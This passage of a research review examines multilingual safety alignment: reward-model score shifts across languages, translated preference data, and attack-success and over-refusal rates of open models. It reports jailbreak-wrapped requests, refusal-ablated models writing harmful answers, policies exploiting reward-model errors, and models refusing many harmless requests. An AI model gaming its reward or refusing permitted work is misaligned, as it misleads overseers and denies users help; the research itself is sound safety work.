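The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, with the same confidence. But a filter that accepts any score above 1 would block the English instructions and pass the others.

Pooled data selection has the same problem. If a developer scores these four answers together and keeps the two with the highest scores for fine-tuning, both will be in the shifted language, one will be the burglary instructions, and the English refusal will be discarded. A developer who built a preference pair from the English refusal and the shifted instructions would label the instructions as better, because they score 2.0 and the refusal scores 1.5. The label would be reversed even though the reward model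 ranked the answers correctly within each language.

### When the shift cancels

If the developer compares only same-language answers to one prompt, the shift doesn't affect the choice. Picking the better of two Hindi answers doesn't require knowing how Hindi scores compare with English ones. The same is true when a developer generates several Hindi answers to a prompt, scores them, and uses a high-scoring and a low-scoring one as a DPO pair.

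Adding a constant c(x) to every reward for a prompt x doesn't change the optimal RLHF policy, so Zhou and colleagues are only partly right to list RLHF among the uses that depend on absolute scores. The optimal policy weights each answer by e^(r/β), so the constant multiplies all the weights for that prompt by e^(c(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one. During training, the constant can still add random variation to the updates because the model samples only a few answers at a time. Subtracting the prompt's average reward from each answer's reward removes that variation.

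A shift in scores between languages can affect RLHF when the policy is free to change language. Suppose a model answers a prompt in the wrong language 5% of the time, and the reward model scores answers in that language one point higher for no good reason. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of switching by e^2, or about 7.4, so the model would switch 28% of the time. This could raise its reward without making it safer or more helpful.

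It is less clear which language the model would switch to. The M-RewardBench tests changed the language of the prompt and the answer together. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) is more relevant because it kept each prompt in its original language and translated the answers into ten languages, although its questions concerned cultural knowledge rather than safety. Two of the reward models favoured English answers, while another was relatively consistent across languages when the prompt was in Chinese. A policy trained with a reward model that favours English might therefore drift towards English, even if that reward model gives high scores to conversations entirely in Hindi.

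Methods that deliberately use several languages need to put their rewards on a common scale. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) rewards answers by measuring their similarity to reference text. The raw similarities differed between language pairs even when the texts meant the same thing, so the method estimates the usual range for each pair from translated and mismatched examples and adjusts the rewards during training. Bradley–Terry scores present a similar difficulty, although they are a different kind of reward.

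*CroCo* argues that DPO needs only a consistent ranking within each language. That holds for its single-language datasets, but its multilingual dataset can pair a chosen answer in one language with a rejected answer in another, which requires reward scores to be on a common scale across languages. The researchers did check that each language appeared about equally often on the chosen and rejected sides.

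*CroCo* found little sign that its reward model scores some languages more generously than others. For answers written by EuroLLM-9B, average scores in seven European languages differed by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a typical spread of about 6 points within a language. But this is weak evidence against such a difference in other languages. Six of the seven languages also appear in the M-RewardBench experiment, where all six were among the ten with the lowest reward-model scores. EuroLLM's answers also weren't translations of one another, so worse answers in one language could have hidden more generous scoring.

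### A shift or a smaller gap?

Scoring only the rejected answers leaves another explanation open. A reward model that can't measure how bad an answer is may give it a middling score. Rejected answers would then score higher in languages the model handles poorly, while chosen answers might score lower. This would shrink the gap between their rewards rather than shift both by the same amount, and a smaller gap does weaken safety training.

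Some of the data fit this explanation. After Zhou and colleagues removed the differences between language averages, English scores still varied the most, with a standard deviation of 5.92, compared with 4.69 for Persian and 4.70 for Hindi. URM-LLaMA gave rejected Hebrew chat answers some of its highest scores, and it ranked only 56% of the Hebrew chat pairs correctly, against 97% in English. For Skywork-LLaMA on safety, the correlation between a language's average score and its pairwise accuracy works out to about −0.5, and languages with higher scores for rejected answers tended to have less accurate rankings. Zhao and colleagues' finding of smaller reward gaps in low-resource languages also fits the explanation.

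A reduced ability to tell good answers from bad ones doesn't seem to fully explain the high scores for rejected answers. URM-LLaMA scored rejected Greek chat answers about as highly as rejected Hebrew ones, yet still ranked 85% of the Greek pairs correctly. Scoring the chosen answers too would show how much of the difference is a general shift in scores and how much is a smaller gap between chosen and rejected answers.

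These reward models also appear to have trouble ranking responses. The paper describes pairwise accuracy as uniformly high, often above 90%, but only one of its eight evaluators, BTRM-Qwen, averaged more than 90% across chat and safety. On safety pairs, Skywork-LLaMA's accuracy ranged from 93% in English to 79% in Arabic. Each figure is based on only about 100 pairs per language, so small differences mean little.

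### Translation and uncertainty as causes

Zhou and colleagues say professionals translated M-RewardBench into every language, whereas its creators describe using Google Translate followed by human checking and filtering. This discrepancy matters because the experiment assumes that each answer means the same thing in every language. If translation removes the mistake that made an answer bad, or blurs its harmful details, a higher score for the translated answer may be correct.

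Translation artefacts could produce the correlation with resource level, since machine translation is usually worse in languages with less text. But all eight evaluators scored the same translations, so artefacts alone can't easily explain why the average scores by language were almost uncorrelated for some pairs of evaluators. Those differences must come at least partly from the evaluators or from how the artefacts affect their scores. Repeating the experiment with professional translations would show how much of the shared pattern remains.

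The researchers' own hypothesis is that models give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured how surprising each answer was to the reward model's base model, using the summed negative log-likelihood:

surprise = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The researchers summed over tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of averaging because text in less familiar languages tends to split into more tokens, and averaging hides the difference. For the base model behind URM-LLaMA, the total averaged 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, while the per-token averages were nearly equal.

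Languages whose answers were more surprising received higher scores. The correlation was 0.81 when the researchers combined the four reward models, but only between 0.35 and 0.67 for the individual models, and the weakest of these correlations could have been due to chance. Other measures of uncertainty gave similar results. For each of two prompted judges, the researchers sampled five explained verdicts per answer and measured how much those verdicts disagreed. Languages with more disagreement had higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68.

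Uncertainty didn't account for the entire effect. Adding the language to a statistical model that already included surprise improved its predictions in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category, all except URM-LLaMA on safety. Together, language and surprise explained only 5% to 14% of the variation in safety scores, since most of it depended on other things, such as the answers themselves.

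If uncertainty directly raised scores, more surprising answers should score higher within a single language. On safety, they did in all 23 languages for URM-LLaMA and in 16 for Skywork-LLaMA, but in only two for each of the other reward models. On ordinary chat, the relationship was often negative. Longer answers also have higher total surprise, so a reward model that favoured long answers could produce the positive results. A better test would be to train a base model on more Hebrew, build a new reward model from it using the same preference pairs, and check whether the Hebrew scores fell.

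### Correcting the scores

A developer can correct a constant shift without knowing its cause. Zhou and colleagues calculated how far each language's average score was from the overall average and subtracted the difference from that language's scores. This has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language. On safety, the correction reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 36.9 points to 12.2. Across all four categories, the average gap fell from 33.4 points to 11.6.

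Some of the remaining gap is probably sampling noise, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of 23 rates. If each rate came from 100 unrelated answers and the true rate was 50% everywhere, the highest and lowest would differ by about 19 points on average. Since the answers here are translations of one another, chance should produce a smaller gap, but perhaps not much smaller than 12 points. The correction also can't remove some real differences, such as the wider spread of scores in English. Some answers also scored unusually high or low in particular languages, which accounted for about 19% of the variation after the correction.

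The correction needs comparable answers in every language. If a developer instead used the model's usual answers, and the Hebrew ones were actually worse, equalising the average scores would raise the scores of bad Hebrew answers. Offsets calculated from rejected answers may also be wrong for good ones. The system has to identify the language of each text reliably to apply the right threshold.

Subtracting a constant also can't change which of two answers in the same language scores higher, so URM-LLaMA would still rank only 56% of the Hebrew chat pairs correctly.

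## What models learn from translated preference data

Flaws in preference data matter for safety only if they change how the trained model answers. Shen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both translated English safety data into other languages, trained models on it, and counted how often the models refused harmful requests. Shen and colleagues found small gains in low-resource languages and blamed weak pretraining, whereas Zhao and colleagues blamed noisy data. Zhao and colleagues found that 100 translated pairs per language could more than halve one model's attack success rate, though the gains varied a lot between languages and models.

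### Starting from a base model

Shen and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a base model with no safety training. They translated HH-RLHF into nine languages with NLLB-1.3B, a smaller version of the NLLB translator. Including English, the data covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They fine-tuned the model on safe answers in all ten languages, trained a reward model on the translated pairs, and then used it for reinforcement learning.

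For the test, they translated harmful English prompts with NLLB-1.3B, translated the answers back with the same model, and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers. Their harmful rate excludes irrelevant answers, which were the majority for every model except Meta's chat version of Llama 2. The last three columns below therefore show how many of every 100 answers fell into each category, calculated from the results for each language.

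| Languages | Training | Harmful rate | Harmful | Refused | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | None | 77.4% | 25 | 8 | 67 |
| High-resource | Supervised | 57.4% | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| High-resource | Supervised, then RLHF | 66.0% | 22 | 12 | 66 |
| High-resource | Meta's chat model | 35.6% | 32 | 58 | 9 |
| Low-resource | None | 80.4% | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Low-resource | Supervised | 70.6% | 20 | 8 | 72 |
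| Low-resource | Supervised, then RLHF | 78.0% | 18 | 5 | 76 |
| Low-resource | Meta's chat model | 57.0% | 21 | 16 | 63 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 percentage points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then raised it by 8.6 and 7.4 points, respectively. The paper's table lists the high-resource reduction as 23.0 points instead of 20.0, apparently because it uses the low-resource starting rate of 80.4%. The paper's text gives the low-resource reduction as under 7 points, although the rates in the table give 9.8. Both errors make the difference between the two groups look larger than it was.

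The counts of harmful answers are less encouraging than the rates. In the low-resource languages, supervised fine-tuning left the number of harmful answers unchanged at 20 in 100. The harmful rate fell only because the model refused more often and gave fewer irrelevant answers. In the high-resource languages, Meta's chat model had less than half the base model's harmful rate, but it gave more harmful answers because it answered nearly every prompt.

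The model in this experiment followed instructions poorly. Even in English, about two thirds of its answers were irrelevant after supervised fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues attribute this to their training data, which covered only safety, so the model learned little about following instructions. The results may not apply to a model that already follows instructions well. Some of the harmful rates are also based on few answers. The 78% rate for Hausa after reinforcement learning covers only the relevant answers, which were 10% of the total.

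### Why reinforcement learning made things worse

The reward model ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones, compared with 50% for guessing. An extra training technique raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. Shen and colleagues suspect that this reward model is why reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning. That makes sense for Hausa or Igbo, since random scores don't consistently reward a policy for refusing.

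But reinforcement learning also undid some of the improvement in English. Supervised fine-tuning on all ten languages lowered the English harmful rate from 86% to 52%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 63%. With English training data alone, the rate was 43% after supervised fine-tuning and 60% after reinforcement learning. That data wasn't translated, and English is Llama 2's best language, so neither translation errors nor weak pretraining can explain this increase. The reinforcement learning probably had a more general problem.

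The reward model is still the most likely source of the problem. Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time with the crowdworkers who labelled this kind of data, so even the English pairs give an unclear signal. A reward model that ranks the dataset's answers a little better than chance might also do worse on the policy's own answers. The run was fairly short, at 1,000 steps, and a longer or better-tuned one might have produced a different result.

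Reversed test labels don't explain the 49.4% accuracy. A perfect reward model would score that low only if about half the labels were reversed, and translators copy labels from English, which wouldn't reverse nearly that many. Either the reward model couldn't read these languages, or the translations had lost whatever made one answer better than the other, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

### A hundred pairs per language

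Zhao and colleagues started with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which already refused most harmful requests in English. Each model wrote its own refusals to 100 harmful English prompts, and these became the chosen answers. The rejected answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers then used Google's machine translation to put everything into six languages, so the Swahili refusals, for example, were in the translation system's style rather than the model's own.

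The training was very light. The model received at most about 260 updates, from up to three passes through 700 pairs in batches of eight.

The main test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers translated by hand. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, 2024) introduced it and reported that fine-tuning ChatGPT on automatically generated multilingual safety data substantially reduced unsafe answers. Zhao and colleagues added AdvBench-X, a translated set of direct harmful instructions. In both tests, GPT-4o translated the answers into English and classified them, and irrelevant answers counted as successful attacks.

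These are Llama-3.1's attack success rates after training with seven of the nine standard methods in the comparison.

| Training | MultiJail, average | MultiJail, Bengali | MultiJail, Swahili | AdvBench-X, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.91% | 49.52% | 37.78% | 48.56% |
| Supervised | 22.28% | 31.75% | 39.37% | 17.27% |
| DPO | 14.65% | 22.86% | 37.14% | 18.23% |
| IPO | 19.10% | 36.51% | 38.73% | 21.88% |
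| KTO | 18.57% | 30.79% | 42.86% | 22.84% |
| ORPO | 11.48% | 18.73% | 21.27% | 10.75% |
| rDPO | 33.34% | 50.79% | 56.83% | 56.62% |
| CPO | 44.23% | 66.98% | 66.98% | 29.23% |

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines imitation of the chosen answer with a comparison of the two answers:

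ORPO loss = −log p_chosen − λ · log σ(log odds_chosen − log odds_rejected)

Here p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the odds are p / (1 − p), and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term trains the model to write the refusal, and the second trains it to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer.

CPO (contrastive preference optimization) also adds imitation to a comparison, but it compares the total log-probabilities of the two answers, which is a problem when refusals are short. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens, a harmful answer has 200, and every token has a log-probability of −1. With β = 0.1, the scaled gap is already 18 in favour of the refusal, so the comparison has almost no effect on training. This could explain why the comparison didn't help, but not why CPO did so much worse than plain supervised fine-tuning.

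DPO more than halved the average attack success rate. The largest drop was in Korean, from 52.38% to 15.87%, and the Bengali rate also fell by more than half. The Swahili rate barely changed, falling from 37.78% to 37.14%, or from 119 to 117 successful attacks out of 315. Seven of the nine methods raised the Swahili rate, two of them by less than two percentage points.

On AdvBench-X, however, the same DPO-trained model improved from 48.56% to 18.23% in Swahili. Its pretraining and training pairs were the same in both tests, so neither can fully explain the difference. AdvBench-X consists of blunt instructions, while MultiJail's prompts are more varied. The model may have learned to refuse obviously harmful requests in Swahili without getting better at recognising less obvious ones. It may also have given more irrelevant answers on MultiJail. The published figures don't separate irrelevant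 answers from harmful ones, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

rDPO, the method designed for reversed labels, made Llama slightly less safe overall, as it might if translation had damaged many pairs but reversed few labels. But rDPO and DPO differed by less than a point on average for Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, so Llama's result may be partly an accident of tuning.

### Better translations and more data

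To test the effect of translation quality, Zhao and colleagues replaced Google's translations with those from three versions of NLLB, with 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. Larger versions generally translate more accurately. The standard methods' results varied considerably with the translator and remained unstable even with the largest version. The base model was Llama-3.1 throughout, so its pretraining can't account for this variation.

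This result is also relevant to the earlier experiment, because Shen and colleagues used NLLB-1.3B as their translator. Gureja and colleagues had found that reward models scored lower on translations from the larger NLLB 3.3B than on Google's. Some of the poor results for Hausa and Igbo could therefore be due to a translator that few developers would choose today.

Another comparison used preference data made partly by language models. In the LIDR method, the model translates the English pairs itself and then trains on them with DPO plus an imitation term. In the MAPO method, the model writes several answers in the target language, and a translation model ranks them by how closely they match the first model's English answer.

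| Training data for Llama-3.1 | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.60% | 49.52% | 37.78% | 31.91% |
| Google's translations, DPO | 6.35% | 22.86% | 37.14% | 14.65% |
| MAPO's data, DPO | 5.40% | 27.71% | 42.86% | 16.42% |
| Llama's own translations, DPO plus imitation | 1.90% | 80.00% | 81.27% | 34.45% |

Training on its own translations made Llama safer in English but far less safe in Bengali and Swahili. The imitation term in the loss may have contributed to the decline by training the model to reproduce bad translations word for word. Because the loss changed along with the data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation quality.

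Weak pretraining can itself cause noisy data. Llama's weak Swahili would lead to poor translations, which would then become its training data. A developer who relies on the model to make its own data therefore can't treat noise and weak pretraining as separate problems.

More data didn't solve the problem either. As Zhao and colleagues increased the number of pairs per language, all methods showed diminishing returns, and the standard ones eventually got worse. They conclude that better supervision matters far more than volume. The decline is consistent with the models memorising bad examples, but it could also have happened because training moved them too far from where they started. Repeating the test with the same number of corrected pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

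### Training only in English

A developer could avoid translation errors by training only on English pairs and relying on the model to apply what it learned to other languages. Shen and colleagues also tested this. The table compares the harmful rates, with a separate average for the four high-resource languages other than English.

| Training | English | Other high-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
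|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| Supervised, English only | 43% | 71% | 82% |
| Supervised, all ten languages | 52% | 59% | 71% |
| RLHF, English only | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| RLHF, all ten languages | 63% | 67% | 78% |

English-only training transferred a little to the other high-resource languages and hardly at all to the low-resource ones. With supervised fine-tuning, adding translated data lowered the harmful rate in low-resource languages by a further 11 points, so the translated data, despite its faults, clearly taught the model something that the English data didn't. Shen and colleagues' abstract describes the improvement from training in lower-resource languages as "minimal", which fits the RLHF results better than the supervised ones.

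Meta's chat model had a harmful rate of 57.0% in the low-resource languages, compared with 70.6% for Llama 2 trained on translated data in those languages. In Kamba, a language of Kenya, the base model's rate was 74% and the chat model's was 44%. Meta didn't disclose which languages its safety data covered, but it seems unlikely that much of it was in Kamba. If most of it was in English, safety training in English can transfer substantially to low-resource languages when there is enough of it and the model has also learned to follow instructions.

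Even so, the chat model gave about as many harmful answers per 100 low-resource prompts as the base model did, although refusals increased from 5 to 16. Neuwinger and colleagues cite a newer study, *RefusEU*, which also found that English-only refusal training transfers unevenly between languages.

Training in another language can also weaken safety even without bad labels. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data in new languages made it less safe. This may partly explain why so many methods made Llama-3.1 worse in Swahili. But they also report a study in which supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO reduced toxicity by 99% in Singlish, Singapore's variety of English. A model that is good at English probably already understands much of Singlish, so this result may not extend to a language like Igbo.

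### Is noise or pretraining to blame?

Shen and colleagues make a reasonable case that the safety gap between the two groups of languages stems from pretraining. Before any safety training, Llama 2 was about equally unsafe in both groups. The gap appeared only after safety training, even though every language had the same amount of training data. Training on Kamba data alone did not help either. ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, gave safer results than Llama 2 after the same supervised fine-tuning.

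None of this rules out noise. Equal amounts of data can differ in quality, because a translator that learned from little Hausa text will probably write worse Hausa than French. The languages with the least Llama 2 pretraining data are therefore likely to have the worst training pairs. One would expect a gap to appear during safety training if the safety data were bad, but also if the model couldn't learn from good data.

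Kamba was also a poor language to generalise from. After supervised fine-tuning on all ten languages, the harmful rate fell by 20 points in Hausa, 12 in Igbo, 10 in Mongolian, 6 in Urdu and only 1 in Kamba. Hausa improved more than Chinese (17 points), Portuguese (16) or French (8). Fewer than a third of the Hausa answers were relevant, so its figure is uncertain, but safety training in Hausa doesn't look hopeless.

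The ALMA comparison is weaker still. After supervised fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in the low-resource languages and 55.0% in the high-resource ones. Both rates are 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The extra pretraining may have helped generally, but it didn't narrow the gap it was supposed to explain. The low-resource text the researchers mention came from Flores-200, a modest collection of translated sentences. A serious test would need much more text in the five languages.

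The three models that Zhao and colleagues trained provide better evidence, because they learned from the same prompts and rejected answers, translated by the same service. Only the refusals differed, since each model wrote its own. If the data were the main problem, the models should have had similar trouble. The table shows their general ability in Swahili and Bengali before training, along with their MultiJail attack success rates. The ability scores come from a multiple-choice knowledge test and a conversation test that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10.

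| Model and language | Conversation | Knowledge | Attacks before | Attacks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, Swahili | 6.15 | 52.4% | 14.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1, Swahili | 3.98 | 40.6% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5, Swahili | 2.37 | 31.5% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Gemma-2, Bengali | 5.66 | 49.9% | 20.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1, Bengali | 3.98 | 41.4% | 49.5% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5, Bengali | 4.49 | 43.2% | 73.0% | 69.8% |

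Models that knew Swahili better were safer in it. Qwen2.5 often produced text unrelated to the prompt, which counted as a successful attack, and its attack success rate stayed above 98% with every standard method. Zhao and colleagues conclude that multilingual safety depends on a model's ability in each language. That seems clearly right for Qwen2.5 in Swahili, where cleaner preference pairs would be unlikely to help a model that can't follow a harmless instruction.

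Bengali doesn't fit the pattern. Qwen2.5 scored higher than Llama-3.1 on both general tests and solved 35.2% of the problems in a Bengali mathematics test, against Llama's 12.4%. Yet it was less safe before training and improved much less with DPO. DPO also had little effect on Qwen2.5 in other languages, including English, where the rate fell only from 12.7% to 11.4%, so weak Bengali can't be the reason. Perhaps the training was too light for this model.

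The choice of loss also matters, even with the same model and data. DPO left Llama's Swahili rate at 37.14%, while ORPO brought it down to 21.27% and MPO, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, to 10.79%. So neither Llama's pretraining nor Google's translations had kept the rate from falling below 37.14%, though a developer who had tried only DPO could easily have blamed either one.

Pretraining seems decisive when a model can hardly use the language. Above that level, the quality of the pairs and the choice of loss make a large difference, but the evidence doesn't show which matters more. A cleaner experiment would be to train two versions of one model, with and without extra Swahili pretraining, on both raw translations and the same pairs corrected by native speakers. If the corrected pairs helped both versions about equally, noise would be a problem with or without the extra pretraining,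 but if they helped only the version with better Swahili, models would need that pretraining before they could benefit from corrected pairs.

Testing through translation adds more uncertainty. Shen and colleagues used NLLB-1.3B to translate both the prompts and the answers, so a competent Hausa model could have received a garbled question and given an irrelevant reply. MultiJail's human-translated prompts avoid this problem, but GPT-4o still translates the answers. Zhao and colleagues justify using GPT-4o by noting that OpenAI lists Swahili and Bengali among the languages it supports. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4o translates harmful answers.

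Neither experiment directly measured over-refusal. Llama's average conversation score rose slightly after DPO, from 5.17 to 5.35, so the model hadn't started refusing everything. But a general conversation test contains few harmless questions that sound dangerous, the kind a model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

### How open models compare in 2026

Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models, most of them much newer than those in the training experiments. For test prompts, they extended two English collections, HarmBench to 60 languages and WildGuard to 44. They used an AI model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, to judge whether each answer complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

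In the table, "English" means the original prompts and "translated" is the average for the translated versions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | HarmBench: English | HarmBench: translated | HarmBench: over-refusal | WildGuard: English | WildGuard: translated | WildGuard: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 45.1 |
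| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 29.6 |

Olmo had the largest gap, complying with none of the 200 English HarmBench prompts but 13.7% of the translated ones. Olmo and the two older Apertus models did worse after translation in nearly every language, so their averages aren't due to a few very bad languages. Qwen3.5 complied with less than 1% of harmful requests in every column, so an open model can evidently have good safety outside English, at least on requests like these.

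Translation probably isn't the only reason for Olmo's rise. The researchers also replaced the harmful phrases in the translated prompts and paraphrased some of the surrounding text, while the English column uses the original wording. HarmBench has been public since 2024, so a developer's safety data could include its prompts or close copies. A model that had in effect learned the original wording would do worse on rewritten prompts in any language, including English. Olmo's rate also rose on WildGuard, from 2.8% to 10.7%, but those translated prompts had been rewritten in the same way.

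Llama is a clear exception to the usual expectation that models are safest in English. It complied with 13.0% of the English HarmBench prompts and 5.3% of the translated ones. On WildGuard the difference was only about one percentage point, which could be chance with 500 English prompts. Llama may interpret harmful requests more accurately in English and give more usable answers. Alternatively, the judge may miss harmful answers in other languages, as GPT-4 did when native speakers checked its verdicts for Aya. No native speakers rechecked Llama's answers, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

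These rates can't be compared directly with the MultiJail figures because Neuwinger and colleagues count only unsafe compliance as a successful attack, whereas Zhao and colleagues also count irrelevant answers. Under the newer, narrower definition, much of Qwen2.5's unrelated Swahili text would have counted as safe. The averages could also hide serious failures in individual languages. For example, a model with a rate of 5% in 40 languages and 31% in the other 20 would average 13.7%, the same as Olmo.

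GPT-OSS was among the safest models on harmful requests, but it refused 31.8% of the HarmBench requests labeled harmless and 45.1% of the WildGuard ones. Some of these refusals may have been justified, because the experts who reviewed the dataset accepted only 65% of its harmless labels. But even if the other 35% of these WildGuard requests were harmful and GPT-OSS refused them all, it would still have refused about 16% of the rest.

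The same trade-off appears within the Apertus family. The newest model complied with 2.8% of translated WildGuard prompts, compared with 10.5% for the older 8B model, but its over-refusal rate was 29.6%, compared with 12.2%. A developer who measured only attack success would see a large improvement and miss that the model refused ordinary questions more than twice as often.

The new Apertus model's extra caution was also fairly easy to get around. Neuwinger and colleagues found that it complied with 1.8% of harmful requests containing local names. When they wrapped the requests in a jailbreak, text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, it complied with 24.6%. Qwen3.5 complied with less than 0.1% of the wrapped requests, but it also refused 31.1% of harmless requests in the same kind of wrapper, so part of its resistance may come from refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak.

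## Building and filtering better multilingual preference data

A developer can try to produce better preference pairs instead of adjusting the loss to tolerate bad ones. The main options are to write new answers in each language, filter out doubtful pairs, and add harmless requests so that the model also learns when to help. Researchers have tested some of these methods on harmful requests and others only on general instruction following.

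### New answers instead of translated ones

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, built preference pairs meant to steer a model away from translationese. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and translated them into 22 languages with NLLB 3.3B. Cohere's multilingual model Command R+ answered each prompt directly in the target language. Command, which works mainly in English, wrote a second answer in English, which the researchers machine-translated. Cohere's reward model then picked the better answer in each pair, rejecting the translated one 91% of the time.

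Here the researchers deliberately made translationese a sign of the worse answer. But Command R+ was also the stronger multilingual model, so the labels mix a preference for natural text with a preference for better answers. In safety data, translationese could instead be a sign of the preferred answer. For example, if a machine translates the refusals and a model writes the harmful answers directly in Swahili, training rewards translationese along with refusal.

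Always using the translated answer as the chosen one may hurt a model in some languages and help it in others. In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained small models with LIDR, which in its original form pairs the model's translations of English answers (chosen) with the answers it wrote directly in the other language (rejected). On general instructions, the win rate of Qwen2.5-3B against GPT-3.5 fell from 18% to 4% in Spanish and from 23% to 3% in Russian. In Chinese it rose from 22% to 52%, possibly because the model translates into Chinese much better.

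Human editing avoids the need for an AI judge. *CAPO* (2025) reuses machine translations that people had already corrected, treating the corrected version as the chosen answer and the raw translation as the rejected one, which gives 100 pairs for each of eight languages. The labels reflect human judgements of correctness and fluency but contain nothing about harm. A safety version could pair corrected refusals with their raw machine translations, but this would improve how the model words its refusals without teaching it when to refuse.

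In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a safety preference dataset, RefusEU, by generating both the refusals and the harmful answers in each of 12 European languages. Language models wrote harmful requests from a list of 14 crime categories and 10 styles of attack, and the researchers kept the requests that both Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, two safety classifiers, labelled unsafe. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the refusals. A copy of that model, from which other developers had removed the internal direction that triggers refusal, wrote the harmful answers. The researchers kept a pair if both classifiers labelled the refusal safe and at least one labelled the other answer unsafe, which left over 4,000 pairs per language.

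A manual audit of 1,200 samples found that every chosen answer was a valid refusal. This is reassuring, but refusals were the easier part to get right because the prompt had told the model to refuse. The data also depend on the two classifiers having labeled the requests correctly, since even a well-written refusal is the wrong answer to a harmless request. The classifiers often disagreed, so the researchers required both to give the same label.

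### How many languages?

Dang and colleagues trained Aya 23 8B, a model that already followed instructions in 23 languages, on four mixtures of their data. They compared DPO with RLOO, an online form of RLHF that scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 200 general instructions per language. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won minus the percentage it lost.

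| Training data | DPO, 23 languages | RLOO, 23 languages | DPO, English | RLOO, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 2.7 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 in total | 4.7 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 in total | 9.9 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 in total | 11.2 | 16.4 | 26.5 | 18.0 |

Training on five languages was enough with RLOO. The model gained 19.4 points in the 18 languages it hadn't seen during this training, compared with 3.8 for DPO. DPO needed data in more languages, and its English result was worst when the 50,000 prompts were split across 23 languages. Each English figure comes from only 200 prompts, though, and could easily be off by ten points.

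This result for online training is much better than that of Shen and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning undid part of the gains from supervised fine-tuning. The reward models probably explain much of the difference. Theirs did no better than chance in low-resource languages, while Cohere's agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of pairs across the 23 languages. But that figure only measures agreement between two models, and the largest RLOO run suggests that the reward model may still have made errors. The policy got much worse after half a pass through the data, and Dang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Training in more languages gives a policy more ways to exploit such errors.

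Unlike Dang and colleagues, Krasnodębska and colleagues tested refusals, using DPO on versions of Llama 3.1 with the refusal direction removed. These are the attack success rates on a held-out part of RefusEU.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
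| 6 high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| 11 languages, without English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The researchers describe the full mixture as the best for both models. Their table supports this for the 70B model but not for the 8B model, whose average over all 12 languages was 3.5% with the full mixture and 2.1% without English. The mixtures also differ in size by a factor of twelve, so the 70B result could reflect the number of pairs as much as the number of languages. Dang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they fixed the total at 50,000 prompts.

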